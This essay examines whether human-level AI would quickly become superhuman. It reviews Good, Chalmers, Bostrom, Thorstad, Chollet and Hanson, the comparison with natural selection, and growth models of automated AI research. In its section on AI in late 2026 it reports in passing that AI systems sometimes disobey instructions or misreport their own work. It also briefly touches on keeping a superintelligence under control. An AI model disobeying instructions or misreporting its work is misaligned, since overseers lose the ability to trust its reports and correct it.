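# Would human-level AI quickly become superhuman? The intelligence explosion argument and the comparison with natural selection

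## What the claim says and what would count as an explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of AI research that progress in AI speeds up sharply. The argument is that building AI is intellectual work, so a machine that can do this work can help build a better machine, which can then do the work better still. If this loop runs quickly, AI would go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them within months or a few years. Researchers disagree about whether this would happen, and people on both sides argue from natural selection, which produced human minds without a designer or a plan.

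### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations leave out this proviso, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it.

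Alan Turing came close to the same idea in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes his expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that counts against his timing more than against the argument, because the argument is about what would follow if somebody built one.

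Good's argument has gaps. His machine starts out better than every human at everything, so the argument doesn't explain how human-level AI would get that far. "Unquestionably" is also too strong, because a machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement or take a long time to do it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop mathematically and point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find as research goes on, or if a scarce input limits the loop.

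### Whether it starts, how fast it runs, how far it gets

Good's sentence runs several claims together, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

At the start of an intelligence explosion, adding many artificial researchers might not speed up research, because experiments need computing hardware as well as ideas, and the training run for a leading AI model can last three months or more however capable the researchers are. Progress accelerates only if each gain in ability contributes enough to the next to overcome these constraints.

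AI progress can be dangerously fast without a runaway process. Suppose AI makes all AI research ten times faster and then has no further effect on the pace. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the world would then get a decade's worth of progress, at the old human pace, every year. Conversely, a process can speed up continuously but start so slowly that decades pass before anyone notices much.

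Ord lists several reasons an intelligence explosion might stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, although people who discuss the idea sometimes assume it would continue until then. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may lack information about whole areas of life, especially knowledge that people cannot put into words. Some limitation in the AI that began the explosion might also stop it early. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not forecast every chaotic system.

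These possibilities can occur in any combination. AI could make two years of progress in two months and then stall below the level of the best human scientists. It could also far surpass them over fifty years without an explosion.

### Three definitions

Part of the disagreement in the current literature is about what the central terms mean. Three papers from August and September 2026 each use them differently.

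In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies trying to automate AI research, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for a much stronger case, in which AI capability goes to infinity in finite time. They call the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human labour or computing hardware.

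Ord mostly uses the term "recursive self-improvement" and defines it broadly. He counts every case in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains fizzle out. Other writers use the term only for full automation.

The difference shows up when the definitions meet the same imaginary futures:

| What happens | Recursive self-improvement (Ord) | Intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues) |
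|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes research a third faster, and the pace then holds steady | Yes | No | No |
| Progress runs ten times faster for two years, then stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three, and so on without end | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row reaches infinity because each waiting time is half the one before. One year plus half a year plus a quarter, continued for ever, adds up to two years, and the model passes every finite level before that date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The word "singularity" alone is less useful because people use it differently. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that it now often means the intelligence explosion as a whole, while Vinge saw its essence as the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

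From here on, "intelligence explosion" has Chan and colleagues' meaning and "recursive self-improvement" has Ord's. The definition that requires a quantity to reach infinity works in algebra but is a poor test of real events. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; the equations would stop fitting first. Whether there is a singularity can also depend on the choice of scale. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between failures goes to infinity on the same day that its score reaches 100%, so only the first measure has a singularity.

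Chan and colleagues' definition avoids that problem by comparing the date when AI reached some level with the date when it would have reached that level at the earlier pace. This requires guessing the earlier pace, which already includes some help from AI. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to define an explosion precisely.

Their paper also focuses on explosions that come from better software (algorithms, data and code) while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, but new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

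"Human-level AI" here means AI that can do the research work of a skilled human AI researcher at comparable cost. This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability. They warn that a company may have such a system and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. "Superhuman intelligence" means performance well beyond the best humans across most intellectual work. AI might become superhuman in one area, such as mathematics or computer security, long before it meets this broader standard.

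### Natural selection and gradient descent as searches

Natural selection works on organisms that copy themselves with small variations. If a variation helps its carriers leave more surviving offspring, it becomes more common over the generations, and later variations build on it. The process involves no planning, so a brain can arise only through a long series of intermediate forms, each of which did well enough at the time to persist. The feedback is also crude, because the number of offspring an animal leaves depends on thousands of genes at once and a good deal of luck.

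Gradient descent is the usual way to train an artificial neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training begins with random values. A program runs the network on some examples, computes a single figure for its error, and uses calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would affect that figure. It then nudges all the parameters at once in the direction that reduces the error. For a parameter w and an error L, the rule is

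new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to w, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Engineers repeat this step a vast number of times. Gradient descent has no picture of the finished network, just as natural selection has no picture of the finished animal, but each of its steps comes with a computed direction.

Natural selection and gradient descent are both optimisers, in the sense that they reliably find rare, high-scoring options in a large space of possibilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the idea with a car in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on the site Read the Sequences. If a car's parts were shuffled at random, the result would almost certainly not even roll. Working cars are therefore a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and something other than chance has to explain why they exist.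 Yudkowsky applies this description to natural selection and human designers, though he grants that it is approximate, since neither pursues one consistent goal. Gradient descent fits it too, because a network with random parameters produces gibberish, and very few of the possible settings produce working computer code.

Yudkowsky's larger point is that natural selection left its own search process almost unchanged. It built cats, but cats did not go on to improve natural selection. He allows a handful of exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed how the search worked. He sees human science as similar, because discoveries accumulate while the brain that makes them stays the same. An AI that could redesign itself would not have that fixed part. Yudkowsky calls his reasoning analogical and says it can support qualitative predictions at best. That seems right, since the contrast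 explains why the future might differ from the past but not how fast an AI would improve.

### Two uses of evolution

People use evolution to support two different arguments. The more modest one is that human-level AI is possible. A blind search produced human intelligence, so a search can find minds of that quality. Engineers can look ahead and borrow ideas, so they might be able to do the same with less effort. This argument doesn't establish how soon human-level AI would arrive or what would happen next.

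The bolder use treats the rise of humans as a precedent for sudden gains. Sceptics of an explosion sometimes suggest that each further step in intelligence might require exponentially more work than the last. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and that successive equal steps in ability do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. If he is right, progress just above human level might be no harder for machines than progress just below it.

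Good himself had made a version of this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), three years before his famous paper. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that most of the difficulty comes in the early stages, so the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would then cost many times more but would probably be achievable, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. "Explosive" development in science would follow, by which Good meant development far faster than ever before. He guessed the date would be 1978.

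The argument's weak point is its assumption that what took natural selection longest is also hardest for engineers. That need not be true. Good's own essay notes that programs of his day already played draughts, which he says a small lizard is totally unable to do. He also allowed that machines might hit a ceiling, being fantastically useful for finding information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people, though he thought this unlikely.

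### AI in late 2026

By September 2026, AI systems had surpassed experts at some tasks but did not match them overall. Chan and colleagues report that AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, and that the best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, which is somewhat easier than passing review at the conference itself. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 could not solve some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Systems also sometimes disobey instructions or misreport their own work. Human-level AI, as defined above, had therefore not arrived. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from the same month suggests that the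 loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, the evidence is all indirect, and it comes from fields that rarely interact. Philosophers can lay out which premises the conclusion needs and whether it follows from them. With growth models, researchers can turn those premises into equations and work out when progress accelerates and when it fades. But the results depend heavily on the form of the equation. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about that form, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity.

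Evolutionary biology offers evidence on how fast selection works and what slows it down, and therefore on how much a better search method could improve on it. If evolution did not need extreme luck to produce intelligence, estimates of the computation it used could put a generous upper limit on what a blind search for intelligence needs. The record of human origins might show whether modest changes to a brain can bring large gains in ability. Experiments on computers can compare evolutionary search with gradient descent directly, but on problems much smaller than building a mind.

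Speed is easier to study in games and other fields where machines have already overtaken people, because the dates are known, but each case covers only one skill. Experiments in which AI systems do AI research come closest to the loop itself. Records of past research can show how much extra effort each advance has required. Laboratory data can show how much AI now contributes, although Chan and colleagues point out that only the companies have much of the data that matters. Surveys record what informed people expect, which is useful where measurements are missing but cannot settle whether those expectations are right.

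## The argument from human-level machines to superhuman ones

Good's argument began with a machine that already surpassed everyone. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, rebuilt it so that it starts from ordinary human ability. He wrote out the premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which of them is false. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
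2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, since the machines would run on hardware much faster than a brain, but his argument uses the more cautious timescales. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still doubt an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, in which years of progress happen in months.

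Each premise also includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision to stop. Chalmers thinks decisions are the most likely defeaters. An AI might also decide not to build its successor if it saw that doing so was against its own interests. The argument leaves open whether anyone would let such machines use their abilities.

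### From human level to slightly above it

Chalmers offers two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is the more modest of the two arguments from evolution, that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution produced it by blind search. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. We would not notice that luck, because observers like us exist only on planets where intelligence evolved.

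The step from human-level AI to slightly better AI depends on how people made the first one. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or carry the learning further. AI companies now use machine learning, and their systems have kept getting better. This is evidence for the premise, and Chalmers did not have it in 2010.

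The step from human-level to superhuman machines requires no self-improvement. The people who built the human-level machine can take it by modestly extending their method. An opponent would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that our ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly our own level. Neither is impossible, but Chalmers says it would be extremely surprising if an undirected process like evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities.

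### The proportionality thesis

Getting from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman machines takes a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

His formal version works as follows. Let G(x) be the ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the ability of the best system that x can create. The thesis holds that if a is more able than b, then

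G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

Suppose the best machine that human researchers can build is 10% more able than they are. By the thesis, this machine can build one at least 10% better than the researchers' best, which is the machine itself. The second machine is therefore at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the human level, and the third at least 1.33 times. The nth machine is at least 1.1 to the power n times the human level, which passes 100 at the 49th generation.

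The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. An eventual limit to growth is therefore not an objection by itself.

But a chain of ever-better machines need not get far. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and its successors gain 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The levels are then 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but none reaches 2. In Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%. These gains compound to a limit about 21% above the starting level. The resulting machines would be more intelligent than people, but the gap would be much smaller than the one between a human and a mouse.

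The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this point against Chalmers, who answered that his definitions exclude shrinking steps, because each generation in his argument has to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. The reply is correct and makes the argument valid, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that successors meeting this requirement will exist.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed how much depends on that claim by replacing machine design with teaching. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, including training teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but its conclusion is hard to believe. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity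 of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Designing AI may differ from teaching in both respects, but that is a claim about AI design and doesn't follow from the argument's logic.

Chalmers's positive evidence was mostly one example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes this example on three grounds. It comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it isn't evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet could not have designed what he designed. And Turing's machines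 had no obvious ability to design anything, which is the ability that would have to grow. These criticisms seem decisive against the example, but they leave the thesis unsupported and don't show that it is false.

### Bostrom's fraction

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, put the same problem into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

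Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's chapter summary, Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise faster after a "crossover", when the AI itself starts to supply much of the effort.

Suppose a system that becomes twice as intelligent also contributes twice the effort. If recalcitrance stays the same, progress is twice as fast. Intelligence then grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, but that percentage could be small. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

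Bostrom gets much faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. A system that is twice as intelligent then does twice the work on a problem that is half as hard, so it progresses four times as fast. In his model, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

He bases the assumption on the history of computing capacity, which had doubled about every 18 months. If people achieved this with roughly constant effort, improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad objects that capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The effort was not constant either, since by 2014 the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research for each doubling as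 it had in 1971. So recalcitrance seems to have risen, at least for hardware.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. An AI could absorb the Library of Congress or run on more and faster hardware. Thorstad grants that these things may well happen, but notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one missing software insight might separate us from superintelligence. Thorstad calls this a restatement of the hope, and it is hard to see what evidence could bear on it in advance.

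### Do diminishing returns stop the process?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are quick because the fish near the surface are easy to fool, but later ones take days or weeks. He argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones doesn't help, because the slowdown comes from a change in the pond rather than in the person fishing.

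Each discovery does get harder, but progress also depends on how much research is done. Suppose AI ability doubles in a year, and each further doubling requires 50% more research than the last. If AI with twice the ability does twice as much research per month, the next doubling takes nine months (12 × 1.5 / 2), and the one after that takes less than seven. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. Returns diminish in both cases, but progress slows down only in the second.

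Progress can accelerate even as improvements become much harder to find. The eighteenfold increase in chip research built up over about twenty doublings in chip density, so each doubling made the next only about 15% harder. AI may be much harder to improve than chips were, but whether progress accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the supply of research grows. Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to put the burden of proof on believers in an intelligence explosion, not as a decisive objection. Another reason he gives is the general rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

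How extraordinary the claim is depends on the version. Thorstad's target is growth that keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An advance that short might meet Chan and colleagues' definition, if AI packed four years of ordinary progress into four months and then slowed. A reader can accept nearly everything in Thorstad's paper and still expect that, but would find it harder to expect machines as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

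Bottlenecks, too, are a matter of degree, because their effect depends on how much of the work can't speed up. Thorstad explains that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. He applies this to the components of an algorithm and to slow physical work such as mining materials, building factories and supplying electricity. But a tenfold speed-up could still be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. If half of the work couldn't speed up, the whole could at most double in speed, and the bottleneck objection would be strong. Some of the items on Thorstad's list, such as building factories, also matter less to an explosion that comes from better software on existing chips.

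His other main objection is that performance has lagged far behind computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponentially more computation brought only linear gains. But this result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead about a hundred to one. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned that almost any measure on which his own argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails.

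Thorstad invited believers to supply a plausible measure that does grow exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that none had. There is now at least one candidate, the length of the research tasks that the best systems can complete, which by Chan and colleagues' figures has grown a thousandfold or more since 2023. But there is no special reason to treat task length as the true scale of intelligence, and companies also used far more computation and human effort over those years. The growth in task length therefore weakens Thorstad's generalisation but does not establish the proportionality thesis.

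### Is intelligence in the brain or in the civilisation?

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the whole argument in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary. Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in our civilisation. He writes that at present "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". If so, building a better artificial brain would do little to increase intelligence while the environment remained the bottleneck.

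Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this describes a human well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" by the standards of 1517.

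The comparison with 1517 partly supports Chollet, because people then had much the same brains but different knowledge, tools and institutions. The comparison with chimpanzees is better for Yudkowsky, because human and chimpanzee brains also differ, although culture accounts for some of the human advantage.

Chalmers had already replied to critics who thought AI would lack embodiment or culture. He argued that if intelligence needs these things, people can provide them by giving the AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings too. This answers the claim that AI could never become intelligent, but it is a weaker reply to Chollet's claim about speed, because an environment that takes years to learn from slows even a clever learner. The problem is smaller for AI research than for medicine or farming, since most AI experiments run on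 computers, but they still need chips and time.

### One project or a whole economy

If intelligence depends so much on civilisation, perhaps progress does too. The economist Robin Hanson took that side in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson answered that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across an economy. To outgrow the rest of the world, he argued, a project would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world, or buy most of its improvements from others, in which case its rivals could buy them too.

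Ordinary economic history supports Hanson's view. Yudkowsky's draws on an unusual feature of AI, that its improvements could go straight back into the system making them without passing through a market. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky also pointed to the recent and "impressively fast" rise in machines' ability at Go, which happened without any AI built to improve itself. This supports his view of how concentrated progress can be, but not his argument about recursive self-improvement, and Go is one game with fixed rules.

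The two men disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. An economy full of competing AI companies could speed up as a whole even if none pulled far ahead of the others, and that would still be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. Hanson's point, if correct, makes it less likely that one company or machine ends up in charge, but it is much weaker evidence that progress would stay slow.

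Hanson later criticised Chalmers from the opposite direction, saying that his conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Hanson argued that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture also develops, so human intelligence would eventually reach any given level without AI. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. Three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people somewhat past today's best minds but would be far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Cultural growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account a gain of that size had taken about 100,000 years.

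### Objections from the theory of computation

Other objections hold that some problems are too hard for any machine, however clever. The essayist Gwern contrasts sorting a list, which stays feasible for almost any amount of data, with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 61 million billion. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but no known method finds the best route quickly in every large case.

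P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed answer that quickly. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for some problems, answers can be checked quickly but no general method can find them quickly. McDermott treated this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, since a superintelligent machine would face the same limit.

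Muehlhauser and his co-author Anna Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but denied that it matters here. An intelligence explosion requires a program to improve until it vastly outperforms humans, not to solve every problem in NP quickly. Humans can't solve those problems quickly either, and delivery companies use routes that are good rather than perfect. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted this rebuttal. McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that none has to be, because a small extension gets past the human level, and more intelligent systems would then think of new methods.

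The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued from computability instead of speed that AI could not rise to superintelligence. An ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class, one able to solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But Chalmers points out that a mouse and Einstein may well belong to the same computational class, and the intelligence explosion argument is about differences like the one between them.

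Alexander Kruel, a blogger, doubts that self-improvement is practicable. In 2010 this was a fair worry. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described "Gödel machines", programs designed to improve themselves, but Chalmers noted that nobody had yet implemented one and that there were large practical obstacles. However, Chalmers's argument doesn't require an AI to modify itself, because it can help design a separate successor, as any engineer does. AI already does some of this work, though it may not contribute enough to speed up development.

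### What is left to measure

In his reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full-blown explosion might largely depend on it. The thesis is about how much a small improvement in a researcher improves the successor it builds. That is a quantity, and further reasoning about premises seems unlikely to settle it.

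In principle, one could test whether improvements compound by giving two AI systems, one 10% better at AI research than the other, the same chips, data and time to build a successor. If the better researcher's successor is also at least 10% better than the other's, the gains can compound. If it is only 5% better, the gains shrink with each generation, and a faster machine only reaches the limit sooner. An intelligence explosion also requires each generation to follow the last quickly, which would have to be measured separately.

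Calling a machine "10% better" requires a scale, and general intelligence doesn't have an agreed one. Chalmers shows that the argument works just as well if we replace intelligence with a narrower ability, such as programming. But then progress in programming has to bring other abilities with it, and he leaves open how strongly they are connected. A machine that is excellent at programming may be poor at chemistry, though it might still be able to build another machine that is good at it.

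The measurement would also be local in the way Thorstad complained about. A result from the systems of 2026 would describe the improvement over one generation, and at 10% a generation it takes 49 generations to multiply an ability by a hundred.

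## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Comparing two AI systems over one generation would measure how strongly improvements contribute to the next round. Growth models use numbers like this to calculate whether self-improvement would speed up or fade. Most recent papers on the subject change one part of a model that economists developed to describe research by humans.

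### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Applied to AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method reaches last year's level with a third of the computation, A has tripled. Jones's equation is

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β allow for diminishing returns.

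λ represents duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or have to wait for one another.

β represents ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

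growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β.

Each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same team can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it by about 29% if β is 0.5. With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore declines for any β above zero. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because it allowed the population to grow, and a larger population found more ideas.

Over long stretches of history this loop may have sped up. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rates of the economy and the population were roughly proportional to population size. Growth like that would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. But world population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so a curve that fits the distant past well can still be a poor forecast.

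### Replacing the researchers

AI changes the equation because efficiency itself supplies labour. Suppose AI has taken over all the research, and let C be the computing power that a company devotes to running its automated researchers. The amount of research labour is then

L = C × A,

because twice the efficiency means twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

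rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β),

where k combines everything that stays fixed. The growth exponent, m, is therefore 1 + λ − β. If m is exactly 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage. Below 1 the percentage falls as efficiency rises, and above 1 it climbs. AI labour adds λ to the exponent and harder ideas subtract β, so the outcome depends on which is larger.

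In this equation, a higher A gives the company more researchers of the same quality but does not make an AI more intelligent, so Ord calls it a model of a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence, but the equation does not model the intelligence explosion itself.

The equation can also give implausible results for the moment when AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly half a million. If AI of expert quality cost no more to run than today's systems, the company would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make progress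 about 16 times faster if λ is 0.3, but 10,000 times faster overnight if λ is 1, which isn't credible. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have validated such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

In a more gradual version, people and AI work side by side, and AI's share of the work rises as it becomes more efficient. Ord notes that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this kind of mixture in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

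### Two numbers that both go by "r"

Papers in this field use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord's r is the growth exponent, called m here. In Chan and colleagues' paper, r is the return to research effort, λ/β. Since β is positive, m and λ/β are each above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Either quantity can therefore be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but they are not interchangeable as measures of how quickly it does.

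The return to research effort, r, is the percentage by which efficiency grows each year when research effort grows by 1% a year. In Jones's equation, steady growth requires the extra labour to offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, and r equals λ/β. Once AI does the research, r% more efficiency is also r% more labour. If r is above 1, a 1% increase in research labour therefore leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and progress speeds up. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past data that AI research might meet this condition.

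The same value of r can go with different values of m. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, r is 1.5 and m is about 1.33. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but m is only 1.1. In the first example, the percentage growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after efficiency improves a thousandfold. In the second, efficiency has to improve ten-billion-fold for the same speedup.

For the table below, λ is 1, hardware is fixed and efficiency starts out tripling every year.

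| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.8 years; pace 0.56 | 2.1 years; pace 1 | 1.5 years; pace 2.2 |
| 100-fold | 7.9 years; pace 0.32 | 4.2 years; pace 1 | 2.1 years; pace 4.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 17 years; pace 0.18 | 6.3 years; pace 1 | 2.5 years; pace 10 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 111 years; pace 0.03 | 12.6 years; pace 1 | 2.7 years; pace 100 |

At r = 0.8, the pace halves once efficiency has risen 16-fold, which takes about 3.6 years. Progress never stops, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. At r = 1.5, the pace is ten times the original after 2.5 years, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite about three months later. If efficiency initially grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the pace reaches ten times its starting value in about 1.2 years instead of 2.5. The starting pace therefore changes the dates considerably,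 but not whether progress accelerates.

Chan and colleagues estimate that the same tenfold increase would take about a year and a half. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates from three areas of AI research. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, an increase of about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The pace has increased tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress, all nine take 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

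The value of λ is questionable, because Jones's equation normally keeps it at or below 1 to reflect that extra researchers get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they made each other more productive. With the same r but λ set to 1, the calculation gives about 23 months. That is still fast, even though the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from a workforce of millions. But it assumes that r stays constant for nine doublings and that no shortage of data or chips slows progress.

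### How long each generation takes

In Jones's equation, a gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that it can matter more than the size of each improvement.

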